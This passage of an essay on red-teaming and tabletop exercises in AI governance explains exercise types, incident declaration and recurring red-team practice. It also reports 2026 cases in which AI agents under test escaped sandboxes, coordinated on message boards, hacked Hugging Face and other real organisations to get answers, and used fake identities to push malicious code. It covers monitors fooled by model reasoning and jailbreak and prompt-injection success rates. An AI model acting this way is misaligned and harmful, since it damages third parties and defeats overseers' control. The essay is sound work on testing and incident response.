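# Red-teaming and tabletop exercises as recurring practice in AI governance

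## What are red-team exercises and tabletop exercises?

A red-team exercise is a planned, authorised attempt to make a system or its safeguards fail, within an agreed scope and time. A safeguard is any measure meant to prevent or limit harm from an artificial intelligence (AI) system, such as a refusal, a filter, an access limit or a shutdown procedure. A tabletop exercise is a facilitated discussion in which the people who would handle an emergency work through a simulated one. Organisations that build or use AI can run both before anything has gone wrong, using red-teaming to test whether the technology withstands attack and tabletop exercises to test whether staff know what to do if it doesn't.

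An incident is a real event that has caused harm or could soon do so, whereas an exercise should harm no one. Incident response is the work of detecting, containing, investigating, reporting and recovering from an incident.

In a hypothetical example, an energy supplier uses an AI agent to answer customer enquiries by chat and email. An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools and takes actions towards a goal with little human oversight. The supplier rents the agent's underlying model from a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models) and built the rest itself. The agent can open a customer's record, which holds an address, a payment history and notes of past calls. It can send customers a copy of their record on request, but must confirm their identity first. A filter then scans the outgoing message and blocks it if it contains somebody else's details.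 The engineers on call have a written procedure for cutting off the agent's access to the records entirely.

The supplier might hire a red team to spend a week posing as customers and trying to get hold of a stranger's record. For a tabletop exercise, the supplier's head of customer service and security lead, a lawyer and a press officer would meet for two hours, without using the agent, and hear that a customer has just posted a stranger's payment history online.

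### From war games to AI models

The "red" in "red team" comes from the colour used for the enemy in war games. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace it to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that they say the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red ones for its opponent. Red-teaming and tabletop exercises therefore have something of a common ancestor. The RAND Corporation, a research institute that ran military simulations for the US government during the Cold War, kept the colours and used red for the Soviet Union.

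After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Department of Defense set up formal red teams with the wider job of challenging the military's own assumptions. A red team in this sense spends much of its time looking for weaknesses in plans. Oren (2026) recounts in *Maximize Your Returns* that the Army began teaching the method at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, in 2004 and withdrew the school's funding in 2021. Oren wants trained red-team members at every stage of planning, not only in the war game where they play the enemy.

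Computer security took the idea more literally. In the 1960s time-sharing let several people use one computer at once, so one user might be able to get at another's data. RAND carried out early penetration studies for the government, in which it tried to get round systems' security controls. According to MacKenzie and Pottinger's *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (1997), a panel under the consultant James Anderson reported to the US Air Force in 1972 that "tiger teams" had succeeded whenever they tried to circumvent the controls of existing systems. The panel thought that patching the holes would be expensive and probably futile, and proposed building security into a small core of the operating system instead. According to Majumdar and colleagues, the US National Security Agency pioneered teams called "red teams" in the 1980s to assess the security of classified systems.

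When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, few people in AI knew the term "red-teaming" unless they had worked in the military or in security. Less than a year later, DEF CON, a leading hacker conference, hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to that time. CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes a typical session in which testers learn what the model is not supposed to do, then prompt it with one strategy after another to make it do that.

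The definition of red-teaming is still unsettled. Participants at a December 2024 CSET workshop generally agreed that it involves adversarial testing, though some practitioners disagree. People also use the term for capability elicitation, which means testing what a model can do at all. These are separate matters for the energy supplier, which already knows that its agent can send records but not whether someone can make it send the wrong ones.

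Majumdar and colleagues argue that AI companies practice red-teaming too narrowly. They want red teams to start before anyone writes code, by asking whether a problem needs AI at all. This is reasonable and close to the Army's usage. But a team that questions a project's premises produces very different evidence from one that tries to extract a customer's record, so a reader who sees "red-teamed" in a company's report needs to know which kind of team did the work.

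### Tests, drills and discussions

In a tabletop exercise, a facilitator presents a scenario and asks questions about it, and the participants discuss their roles, how they would coordinate and what they would decide, without deploying any equipment. This usual definition comes from outside AI, in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Guide to Test, Training, and Exercise Programs for IT Plans and Capabilities* (NIST SP 800-84; Grance, Nolan and colleagues, 2006).

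In NIST's guide, a test uses a measurable standard to find out whether a system or component works, for example after someone cuts its power. An exercise simulates an emergency to find out whether a plan is workable. The term "red-team exercise" is still in use, but by these definitions it is a slight misnomer, because AI red teams mostly attack systems rather than evaluate plans.

The *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP)* (2020), the exercise doctrine of the US Federal Emergency Management Agency, has a much broader readership, from local governments to public health bodies. It divides exercises into discussion-based ones, in which participants talk, and operations-based ones, in which they respond in real time, for instance by starting communications or mobilising people. Each group contains several types, shown here with examples from the energy supplier.

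| HSEEP type | What participants do | At the energy supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Seminar (discussion) | Hear an overview of plans, policies or ideas | The security lead explains a new incident plan to managers |
| Workshop (discussion) | Produce a document together | Lawyers and engineers draft a rule for switching the agent off |
| Tabletop exercise (discussion) | Talk through a scenario with a facilitator | Managers decide what to do about a leaked payment history |
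| Game (discussion) | Make decisions under set rules and explore the consequences, often in teams | One team plays a data thief, another plays the supplier |
| Drill (operations) | Carry out a single function against a set standard | An engineer has ten minutes to cut a copy of the agent off from dummy records |
| Functional exercise (operations) | Do their jobs in real time, while usually only simulating the movement of resources | Staff spend an afternoon running their response to a fictional leak |
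| Full-scale exercise (operations) | Respond in real time with real people and resources, often alongside other organisations | The supplier, the model's developer and outside investigators mobilise their teams together |

Grance and colleagues' terms do not quite match HSEEP's. They give the timing of a call tree, in which staff pass an alert down a list by telephone, as an example of a test, but under HSEEP it looks more like a drill. They also concede that some people say "tabletop" for any discussion-based exercise, and they do not present their own definitions as final. So when a company reports that it "ran an exercise", the important question is whether participants carried out any actions or only described what they would do. Describing a response takes fewer resources than carrying it out and is still useful. It is also safer for participants. HSEEP advises reminding them that they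 are making decisions in a no-fault environment, which presumably makes it easier to admit that they do not know whom to call.

### Benchmarks, penetration tests and audits

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines red-teaming as an organised search, by people assigned to the job, for an AI system's weak points and limits and for ways to misuse it. This search distinguishes red-teaming from a benchmark, which measures performance on a fixed set of tasks. For a benchmark, the supplier might ask its agent the same 500 customer questions after every update and count the right answers. A red-teamer adapts to the agent's responses, trying something else when it refuses a request.

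In a penetration test, authorised experts or AI systems simulate a cyberattack on a computer system, network or application so that its owner can fix weaknesses before a real attacker exploits them. A tester could do this by reaching the supplier's records through an unpatched server, without interacting with the agent. An AI red team would more likely go through the agent, perhaps with an email that tricks the agent into treating a stranger's account as the sender's.

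An audit is a formal review of whether an organisation or system complies with standards, policies or procedures. Suppose the supplier requires a red team to attack each new version of the agent before release. An auditor could ask for the records from the last four releases. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) stress in *Frontier AI Auditing* that the purpose of an audit is assurance, which means that a qualified party examines activities, records, technologies and claims so that others can rely on the conclusion. Red-team results can serve as evidence in an audit, but they cannot show whether the company follows its own rules.

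The boundary between AI red-teaming and penetration testing is disputed. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) argues that AI red-teaming is a specialised branch of the older security practice, and that AI red teams should also examine the parts of a system that are not AI. CSET has a similar concern about exercises that test a model in isolation, since some failures arise only when the model exchanges data with other services. This seems clearly right for an agent like the supplier's, because manipulating a model that has access to customer records could cause a data breach as well as embarrassment. The connection between the model and those records is therefore the most important part for a red team to test.

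### What each exercise examines

A red-team exercise tests the system and its safeguards, while a tabletop exercise tests plans, authority and communication. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) shows that In-Q-Tel, a non-profit investment firm that works with US intelligence agencies, has done both with deepfake detection tools, which judge whether a video is fake. One of its red-team case studies evaluated the risks of such a tool. In one of its tabletop exercises, a data scientist discovers that a fictional tool is biased while officials are relying on it to assess a video with grave geopolitical consequences. Skill at attacking software won't help the players, who have sixty minutes to decide what to do.

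Good results in one exercise are therefore weak evidence of how the other would go. Suppose a red team spends a week attacking the supplier's agent and fails to extract a single record. On a Saturday two months later, a faulty software update mixes up customer accounts, and the agent emails 300 people the wrong payment history. The engineer on call knows how to cut the agent off but not whether she is allowed to, and the head of customer service is on a plane. The red team's result was accurate, but it doesn't help the engineer. Or suppose the managers handle their tabletop scenario well, and the next morning a stranger talks the agent into sending him someone else's record. The managers could not have learned from their discussion that he would succeed.

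Brennen reports that In-Q-Tel analyzed 169 AI incidents covered by the media between 1988 and 2021 and found that 95% were unintentional. The sample ends before companies released agents like the supplier's to the public, and it would not include attacks that nobody noticed or disclosed, so the figure is a poor guide to the present mix. Even so, the share of incidents without an attacker is a reason not to use a red team in place of a tabletop exercise.

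Red-team and tabletop exercises partly overlap. Some red teams attack without warning the defenders, to learn whether anyone notices. Both kinds of exercise apply to a shutdown procedure, because the switch has to work and somebody has to have the authority to use it.

A red team works under rules of engagement, which set out in writing what it may attack, what means it may use, who knows about the test and when it must stop. The facilitator of a tabletop exercise advances the scenario with injects, new pieces of information that force a decision, such as a call from a journalist or the news that the leaked record belongs to a judge. Both practices produce findings, which are weaknesses that an exercise has shown, recorded with their evidence and severity. The organisers write an after-action report on what the exercise tested, what happened and what must be corrected. Each corrective action,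 a change made because of a finding, has a named owner and a due date. A retest repeats the original test to check that the correction works.

### Why reviewers want a series of results

The after-action report is partly for people who were not at the exercise, including those who conduct governance reviews. A governance review is a meeting or process in which people with authority over a system, such as a board, risk committee, auditor or regulator, examine evidence and decide what may continue, what must change and who is answerable.

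Suppose the supplier's risk committee learns in March that 12 out of 200 attacks got a stranger's record out of the agent. The attack success rate, meaning the share of attempts that produced the outcome the safeguard was meant to prevent, is 6%. The committee can see that the agent has a weakness, but not whether it is getting better or worse. The figure may also soon be out of date, because companies keep changing their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading in some respects "within days or weeks". CSET likewise notes that red-teaming captures a model at one moment, so tracking change takes regular exercises.

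In the same example, a retest in June, after the engineers have corrected the filter, brings the rate down to 2%. In September it rises to 9%. The supplier had moved to a newer model in August, and nobody had checked that the correction still worked. From the September figure alone, the committee could have seen that the agent was weak, but not that an earlier fix might have stopped working. But red-team results also change when the members of the team change, and September's attackers may have been better. The committee should ask whether they repeated the March attacks before trying their own.

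Tabletop exercises benefit from the same treatment. HSEEP recommends that senior leaders receive an analysis of issues and trends across all of an organisation's exercises, with a running update on corrective actions, rather than a stack of after-action reports. At the supplier, such an analysis might show that managers took twenty minutes in their first exercise to work out who could order the agent's shutdown, answered at once in the second, and took twenty minutes again in the third because the person who knew had left the company.

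## How does scheduled testing differ from incident response?

A scheduled exercise starts on a chosen date, while an incident starts when something goes wrong, often well before anybody notices. Most of the other differences follow from this. For example, an energy supplier can postpone a red team's visit by a week if its engineers are busy with a release, but it can't choose when a customer posts a stranger's payment history online.

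| | Scheduled exercise | Incident response |
|---|---|---|
| What starts it | A date in the calendar or a planned event, such as a new release | An alert, a complaint or a call from somebody affected |
| Who sets the pace | The organisers, who can pause or postpone | The attacker or the fault, along with regulators and journalists |
| Aim | To find weaknesses | To limit harm and restore normal service |
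| Who is in charge | The red-team lead or the facilitator | An incident lead who can shut systems down |
| Tolerable harm | None to anyone outside the agreed scope | Harm has often happened already, and responders may cause disruption to prevent worse |
| What goes on record | Every attempt and decision, including attacks that failed | Whatever the logs captured, plus the responders' notes |
| When the work is finished | When a retest shows that the corrections work | When the danger is over, service is back and those affected know what happened |

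Scheduled testing makes progress easier to measure because it records failed attacks as well as successful ones. The supplier's March exercise gave the risk committee an attack success rate. After a real leak, the supplier would know that one customer had obtained a stranger's record, but probably not how many others had tried and failed.

Exercises are easy to distinguish from incidents unless they harm somebody. In the summer of 2026, two frontier developers and a government institute disclosed that their exercises had caused such harm.

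### The 2026 tests that became incidents

OpenAI, Anthropic (the developer of the Claude models) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, were measuring how well AI agents could hack. Such tests examine what a model can do, so they are red-teaming only in a looser sense, but they count as scheduled testing here because they are planned and authorised. All three organisations ran the models without the filters that normally block hacking, to measure the models' full ability.

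OpenAI ran its test, a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym, in sandboxes, isolated computing environments meant to keep an agent away from the internet and the company's other systems. There were warnings before July. In late May, during training, an internal team saw an agent leaving messages for other agents on a shared service, as well as instances of forbidden internet access. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run. The on-call staff advised that the run could continue.

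On July 4 the agents' activity crashed the shared service. The next day responders opened a security incident, found that somebody had taken administrator-level control of the service, and took it offline. They repaired it, told the software's developer about the flaw on July 6, and let the tests resume on July 7. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders handling the incident did not know about the agents' message board, which the other team had seen in May.

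By July 8 agents were back on the internet. Between July 11 and 13 they compromised parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, while looking for answers to their test questions. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, described an attack by unknown parties using AI agents and said that the company had told law enforcement. On July 17 OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe.

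Two days later, an alert about unusual activity in its research systems led OpenAI to investigate its agents. On July 20, its responders found Hugging Face credentials in files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed it had already replaced two of the credentials during its own response. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day that the two investigations were probably about the same event, and disclosed the event publicly on July 21.

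The announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began reviewing transcripts (records of what a model wrote and did) on July 23 and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. By July 24 it had found three incidents, involving six of 141,006 runs. The tests took place in environments built by an outside partner, Irregular. Anthropic told the models they had no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the models did have access and broke into the systems of three real organisations. One model continued after recognising that its target was real, while another stopped.

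Anthropic contacted Irregular and the three organisations on July 27 and published its account on July 30. By then Anthropic had reached two of the organisations, and neither had noticed anything. In August, while preparing transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, Anthropic found transcripts that its first search had missed, including evidence of a fourth incident, from January.

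AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test that deliberately gave agents internet access. On July 28, the institute's security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Staff declared an incident and had stopped every run within an hour of the alert. Agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across 10 of the 122 runs. In the worst case, an agent created fake identities to pressure the maintainer of an open-source project into approving malicious code, but the maintainer refused. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* credits a student in Texas with warning the maintainer. AISI told GitHub, which hosts the project, before going public on August 4. It also contacted others affected.

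AISI caught its agents after about three days, and OpenAI caught its own about eight days after the attack on Hugging Face began. Anthropic took roughly three months to find the earliest of its first three cases and seven months to find the one from January. Monitoring probably explains much of the difference. Alerts led AISI and OpenAI to their agents, whereas Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that for most evaluations the company had reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

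All three organisations changed how they test. OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of its more capable models' written reasoning whenever they use tools in a test. Responders to the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also revising its incident response plan to clarify who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

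At Anthropic, a monitor now blocks apparent escape attempts as they happen, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also asks outside testers to verify before every evaluation that the sandbox is sealed, and to phrase limits as instructions. The instruction "You should not access the internet" still sets a clear limit if a connection has been left open, whereas the statement "You do not have internet access" becomes false. AISI now requires a justification for giving agents internet access and is adding monitoring that can block an action during a test.

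Anthropic and AISI have also decided to check that a task has a solution before giving it to an agent. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 (22%) of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on their message board. Agents with no legitimate way to finish apparently looked for another way. This doesn't fully explain the behaviour, since AISI saw similar behaviour in some runs where the agent had everything it needed to solve the task as intended.

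### When to declare an exercise an incident

A test becomes an incident when its effects reach people or systems outside the agreed scope, or are about to. This can happen without a sandbox escape, so a rule that covered only escapes would miss some incidents. OpenAI's agents broke out of a sandbox, but the Claude models in Anthropic's tests used a connection that somebody had left open by mistake, and AISI's agents used one that the institute had given them.

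A workable rule therefore has to cover where a test's effects land as well as whether its barriers hold. Anyone running or monitoring a test should declare an incident as soon as there is good reason to think that

- the test has affected a person or system outside its agreed scope, or
- a barrier that keeps the test within its scope has failed, even if no harm has followed.

If nobody can rule both out within a short, preset time, they should declare one anyway. OpenAI's new 30-minute limit is similar, but it only requires responders to pause.

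The barrier that isolates a test is separate from the safeguard that the testers are trying to defeat. Suppose the supplier's red team works on a copy of the agent with made-up customers and gets it to send a stranger's record. This is a finding, because the team was testing the filter that failed. If the record belongs to a real customer because somebody loaded the wrong database, the supplier has an incident, even though the testers did nothing different.

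By this rule, OpenAI would have declared an incident in late May, when its staff first saw agents reaching the internet against the rules, and again on June 27. This might not have protected Hugging Face, but OpenAI accepts that some early signals should have triggered an earlier response. It opened an incident on July 5, but the tests resumed two days later. Engineers had closed the route they knew about, and the agents found another. Before restarting a test, an organisation should repair the hole the agents used and be able to explain why they were trying to get out.

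A rule this strict can produce false alarms, and people who hear too many of them may stop listening. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed its monitors' warnings about flawed training tasks as false positives, so the tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. But pausing a test is usually much less disruptive than shutting down a product. If the supplier cuts off its live agent, thousands of customers may be left waiting, whereas pausing a red-team exercise mostly affects the red team. Long pauses can do more harm, and OpenAI reports that the work following the Hugging Face attack caused significant costs and delays to its research. A declaration can start with a halt to the run and a phone call, and expand if the facts require it.

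Once someone declares an incident, the testers should stop, keep their logs and hand over to the incident lead. The lead, rather than whoever designed the test, then decides who needs to know and when the test can restart.

The rule also applies to past tests, since a test can do harm without anyone noticing. On August 31, METR (2026) reported that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

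### False alarms and real intruders

During an unannounced red-team exercise at the supplier, the engineer on call might see customer records leaving at midnight and treat it as a theft. That would be the right reaction, and the exercise is partly a test of it. But she could do harm if she then cut off the agent for every customer or called the police. So somebody with authority on the defenders' side has to know about the exercise, be reachable at any hour, and call it off before the response does damage. If the response has already harmed customers, the supplier should declare an incident. Otherwise the mix-up is only a finding, and it reflects well on the defenders.

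The July attack must have felt much the same to the staff at Hugging Face, except that nobody there had agreed to a test. The attack was real, and Hugging Face rightly treated it that way by bringing in forensic specialists, replacing credentials and rebuilding machines. A contact person is useful only if the testers know what their test is doing. A contact at OpenAI could not have explained the attack on July 17, because OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were responsible.

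The opposite mistake is to treat a real attack as part of the exercise. Suppose the supplier's red team finds an account it did not create copying customer records. The testers may assume a colleague created it, and the defenders may assume the testers did. If a quick check with the red-team lead does not confirm that the account is part of the exercise, the supplier should declare an incident, whatever the scope of the exercise.

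The red team should then stop, because each further step would mix its own traces with the intruder's. It should report by phone, since the intruder may be reading company email. It should also give the investigators a timestamped list of everything it did, so they can exclude those actions.

The team must also account for whatever the attacks left behind. OpenAI discovered during its investigation that on July 19, agents in a separate OpenAI test had used material left over from the earlier attacks to regain administrator access to the shared service. Human intruders can use such material in the same way.

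### Why incidents cannot replace exercises

A real incident does not replace a scheduled exercise, though an organisation that has just been through one may feel that it does. Serious incidents are rare, and they are a poor sample of what could go wrong. After finding the January case, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no further incidents of similar severity. All four incidents it knew about had happened in environments from the same partner, where somebody had left the internet connected, so Anthropic learned a good deal about that mistake but very little about mistakes that nobody has made yet.

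Each incident happens only once, so luck plays a large part in how it ends. Anthropic first described it as a hopeful sign that one model stopped after realising its target was real. When Anthropic later re-ran that model from points in the same transcript, it kept attacking in most of the new runs, so the original outcome may have been luck. Nobody could have learned this from the incident alone, but a scheduled test can repeat the same situation a hundred times.

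People investigating a real incident may face legal claims, so they have more reason to be careful about what they write down than people in an exercise do. OpenAI's response involved outside lawyers and experts retained to assist them, including the security firm CrowdStrike, which is sensible for a company whose agents have broken into somebody else's systems.

Public disclosure puts incident response under time pressure. In July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, meaning their disposition to act as intended. It had largely accepted the models' written statements that they were in a simulation. It later concluded that the models had been biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it, and that it should not have made such strong claims. Anthropic attributes the limits of the earlier analysis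 to its wish to disclose quickly, which also shaped the search that missed the January case. Disclosing quickly was still the right choice because three organisations needed to know.

Outside investigators can offset some of this pressure. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff members and a contractor for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined the agents' behaviour in the OpenAI case.

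Incidents differ from exercises in that the stakes are real. If OpenAI's on-call staff were told in a tabletop exercise that agents in a hacking test were probing the company's network, most participants would surely say that the test had to stop. On June 27, during a real evaluation, the staff let it continue. An exercise can show what people know they ought to do, but it is much weaker evidence of what they will do when stopping has real downsides.

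AI models may behave differently in a test than in a real incident. Anthropic recreated parts of its incidents as tests, and in one of them Claude Mythos 5, the model behind the most worrying of the real cases, took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models did so about 30% of the time. In a simulated replica of the Mythos 5 case, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated. Anthropic is rightly cautious about what they would do on the real internet.

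### How each improves the other

The standard American guidance treats exercises and incidents as sources for the same list of improvements. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) is the third revision of NIST's SP 800-61 and replaced an edition from 2012. It ties incident response to version 2.0 of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, which sorts security work into six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. In its announcement of the guide, NIST (2025) stressed that all six matter to incident response, which on this view begins long before an alarm.

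NIST places the framework's Improvement category under "identify" rather than "respond" or "recover". Its four entries, as listed in Open Security Architecture's *NIST Cybersecurity Framework 2.0*, cover improvements from evaluations, from security tests and exercises, and from day-to-day operations, as well as the upkeep of incident response plans. The entry on exercises includes those run jointly with suppliers, which is relevant to what happened between Anthropic and Irregular. Cloudaware's *ID.IM-02*, a copy of that entry, gives as one example using findings from tabletop exercises, simulations and tests to improve future incident response.

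NIST wrote the framework for cybersecurity in general, and it does not fit well when an AI agent misbehaves during a test. OpenAI observes that such behaviour does not always match the usual categories of safety or security incident, and recognising it may take several specialist teams. An organisation could follow the framework faithfully and still have no one responsible for noticing that its agents are leaving each other messages.

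Incidents are a good source of scenarios because they include things planners did not think of. Before July, Anthropic had never tested a model on a hacking task that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its scope. It has since added such a task to its pre-release tests. It also ran its monitors on the incident transcripts to see what they would have caught. The new live monitors caught the behaviour reliably, but a separate set that reviews transcripts afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake. Anthropic is working on a correction for this.

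OpenAI also built a new test that measures how often a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. OpenAI found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the public ChatGPT product's software and instructions.

When responding to an attack, Hugging Face unexpectedly found that it could not use leading commercial models to analyse the attack logs. The providers' safety filters blocked its requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to a model that it could run on its own machines, and now advises others to have one ready beforehand. A facilitator could introduce the same setback during a tabletop exercise and learn within minutes whether the supplier has an alternative.

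Exercises in turn correct the plan for the next incident. Suppose the supplier's facilitator bases an exercise on the events of June 27. Monitoring shows that an agent under test has contacted a real customer, but the engineer running the test says it needs only two more hours. If the managers cannot agree on who may overrule him, they have found a gap in the plan and can fix it before a real incident. Preparing only for a repeat of the last incident carries some risk, though. Anthropic expects that its tests still have other gaps, so some scenarios should be invented.

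### Separate owners and budgets

It is less clear whether the same people should run both, and the arguments rest more on common sense than on data. An incident can take up everyone's time at once, so if one manager pays for exercises and incident response out of the same budget, the exercises will be cut first in a year with many incidents. Responders who wrote the plan may also unintentionally favor scenarios that it handles well, while a separate owner has less reason to do so.

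On the other hand, separate teams lose information. One group at OpenAI had seen the warning signs in May, and another led the response in July without knowing what those signs meant. Anthropic and Irregular each misunderstood what the other had set up. Separating the people who run exercises from the people who respond to incidents could easily cause more such failures. Responders also learn a lot from attacking their own systems, and a small organisation may have only one person who can do either job.

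The best compromise is probably for someone outside the response team to control the exercise calendar and a budget that can't be spent on incidents. The responders would still take part, and corrective actions from both exercises and incidents would go on a single list. The supplier doesn't need a new department for this. Its lawyer could keep the calendar, with the right to refuse if the security lead asks to postpone an exercise for a third time.

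## How is a recurring red-team exercise run?

Each round of a recurring red-team exercise follows the same steps. The organisers choose the harms to test for, settle on one version of the system, write the rules of engagement, and decide how much access and time the testers get. The testers attack the system and log every attempt. Graders decide which attempts succeeded, someone rates the weaknesses by severity, and engineers correct them. After a retest, the organisation adds the successful attacks to a set of tests that it reruns on every new version.

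Suppose the energy supplier's calendar puts its next exercise in January. After September's poor result, the supplier hires five testers for two weeks.

### Choosing the harms and fixing the version

Microsoft's AI red team, formed in 2018, had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products by October 2024. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich et al., 2025) draws on that work and advises starting from the damage a failure could do, then working backwards to how an attacker could cause it. A team that starts from a favourite attack technique is more likely to find problems that don't matter. The possible damage depends on how the model is used as well as on the model itself. A model that summarises patient records can hurt people in ways it couldn't if it were helping with short stories.

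The supplier's agent handles customer records, so the organisers worry about privacy and fraud. They turn these worries into four forbidden actions, each specific enough for two people reading the same log to agree on whether it happened. The agent must not

- open a record before it has confirmed the customer's identity,
- send a record to anyone other than that customer,
- pass on payment details that did not come from the supplier, or
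- open any record after an engineer has cut off its access.

Failures can happen without an attacker, and Microsoft's testers also play ordinary users who trigger harmful output by accident. Bullwinkel and colleagues consider this probably worse than the same output after a deliberate attack. The supplier's testers should therefore spend some of their time posing as confused customers rather than thieves.

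The organisers then freeze a copy of the whole system, including the model, its instructions, the filter and the connection to the records. Without a fixed version, nobody can say later what the testers attacked. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the company's new model in September, warns that its figures for older models may come from later versions of those models. It adds that scores from different system cards are generally not comparable, because policies, graders and test sets change.

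Freezing is harder for the supplier than for OpenAI, because the supplier rents its model and the developer may update it during the fortnight. The supplier should ask for a fixed version. If it can't get one, it should at least record the date and time of every attempt. The supplier's engineers should also not change the copy until testing ends, even if they repair the live agent sooner.

### Rules of engagement, access and effort

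The supplier's rules of engagement fit on two pages. The testers may use chat and email to attack the copy, which holds only made-up customers. They may not contact real customers, deceive staff or attack the model developer's servers. The rules list everyone who knows about the exercise and give the phone number of someone who can stop it at any hour. If a message leaves the copy or a real customer's name turns up, the testers stop and call that number. Before the first attack, an engineer tries to send an email from the copy to an outside address and confirms that it doesn't arrive. A check like this might have caught the open internet connection in Anthropic's tests.

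The developer also needs to know about the exercise, because red-teamers look like criminals to it and it might close the supplier's account. Testers who want help from an AI model may also be refused. Anthropic says the filters on Claude Fable 5 will block requests for penetration testing and red-teaming until the company has better ways to limit such help to people it can trust. A red team that plans to use a model as an attacker should therefore arrange access weeks ahead.

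Some rules protect the testers. People who spend their days drawing disturbing material out of a model need to be able to step away, and Microsoft's team treats the option to do so, along with mental health support, as part of running an exercise.

The organisers also decide how much to tell the testers. Real attackers start from outside, but a two-week exercise may not give testers enough time to find out how a system works. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, runs a public competition called the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, in which participants attack an AI agent by hiding instructions in material it will read, such as an email or a web page. Participants see the conversation so far and know exactly which action they have to trigger. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, acknowledge that this is more than most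 real attackers would know. However, participants get only one message per attempt and cannot adapt to the agent's reply within the same conversation.

The organizers also choose whether to leave the safeguards on. OpenAI ran its main tests of Astra against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) without the filters that customers' requests pass through, so those results cover one layer of protection. CSET suggests testing guarded and unguarded versions side by side to see what the safeguards add. The supplier leaves its filter on but logs what the agent tried to send before the filter acted, which gives it some of the same information without extra tests.

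The supplier plans 400 attempts, 100 for each forbidden action. Five testers each make eight attempts a day for ten working days, which leaves them time for long conversations and careful notes.

A red-team report is hard to interpret unless it states how much effort the team spent, because effort strongly affects the results. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that AISI's red team needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT chatbot. A team that stopped after three hours might have concluded that the safeguards worked.

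Six hours is a long time by earlier standards. Microsoft's account, with data ending in October 2024, describes most models as easy to jailbreak. Since then, the AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Frontier AI Trends Report* has found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart, for certain kinds of malicious request. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, the head of AISI's red team, describes a rise from ten minutes to seven hours over six months. But AISI still got past the safeguards of every system it tested.

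### Attacking and keeping score

Testers try simple attacks first. In Microsoft's experience, tricks that anyone could type often work as well as attacks that need heavy computation and full access to the model. The team's more elaborate successful attacks combined simple steps against several parts of a product. In one operation, testers used the model to discover internal functions, tricked it into writing a script that ran them, and extracted private user data.

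The supplier's testers should put much of their effort into email, because strangers can write whatever they like in one. In a larger 2025 competition that Gray Swan ran with AISI, attacks through outside material succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, and attacks typed directly to the agent succeeded in 5.7%. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that the gap was widest for forbidden actions, where the rates were 36.8% and 4.2%.

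The supplier's log records every attempt, successful or not, including the time, the tester, the forbidden action, the whole conversation and everything the agent did.

The organisers also have to decide what counts as an attempt before the exercise starts. Participants in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena could try an attack and see the agent's response before deciding whether to submit the attack for judging. After removing duplicates, Dziemian and colleagues counted 271,588 attempts, 67,634 submissions and 8,648 successes. The paper uses the success rate per attempt, which was 3.2%. The rate per submission was 12.8%, which would make the same models look four times weaker. The supplier counts each new conversation as one attempt, however many messages it takes.

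Grading is easy when a forbidden action leaves a trace. The Arena used a program to check whether the agent had taken the harmful action. In most scenarios, an AI judge also scored the agent's final reply from 0 to 10 for whether it hid the attack from the user, and an attack had to pass both checks. The AI judge's passing score of 7 was based on experience in earlier competitions rather than tests on the new data. In the 2025 competition, an AI judge ruled first, and participants could appeal to human experts.

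Bullwinkel and colleagues find that AI judges work well enough for simple questions, such as whether a reply contains hate speech, but are less reliable in fields like medicine and cybersecurity, where the team has brought in specialists. At the supplier, a program can check the logs for opened records. A person reads every reply that mentions a payment, because the agent might word false bank details in many ways.

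### From twelve successes to three weaknesses

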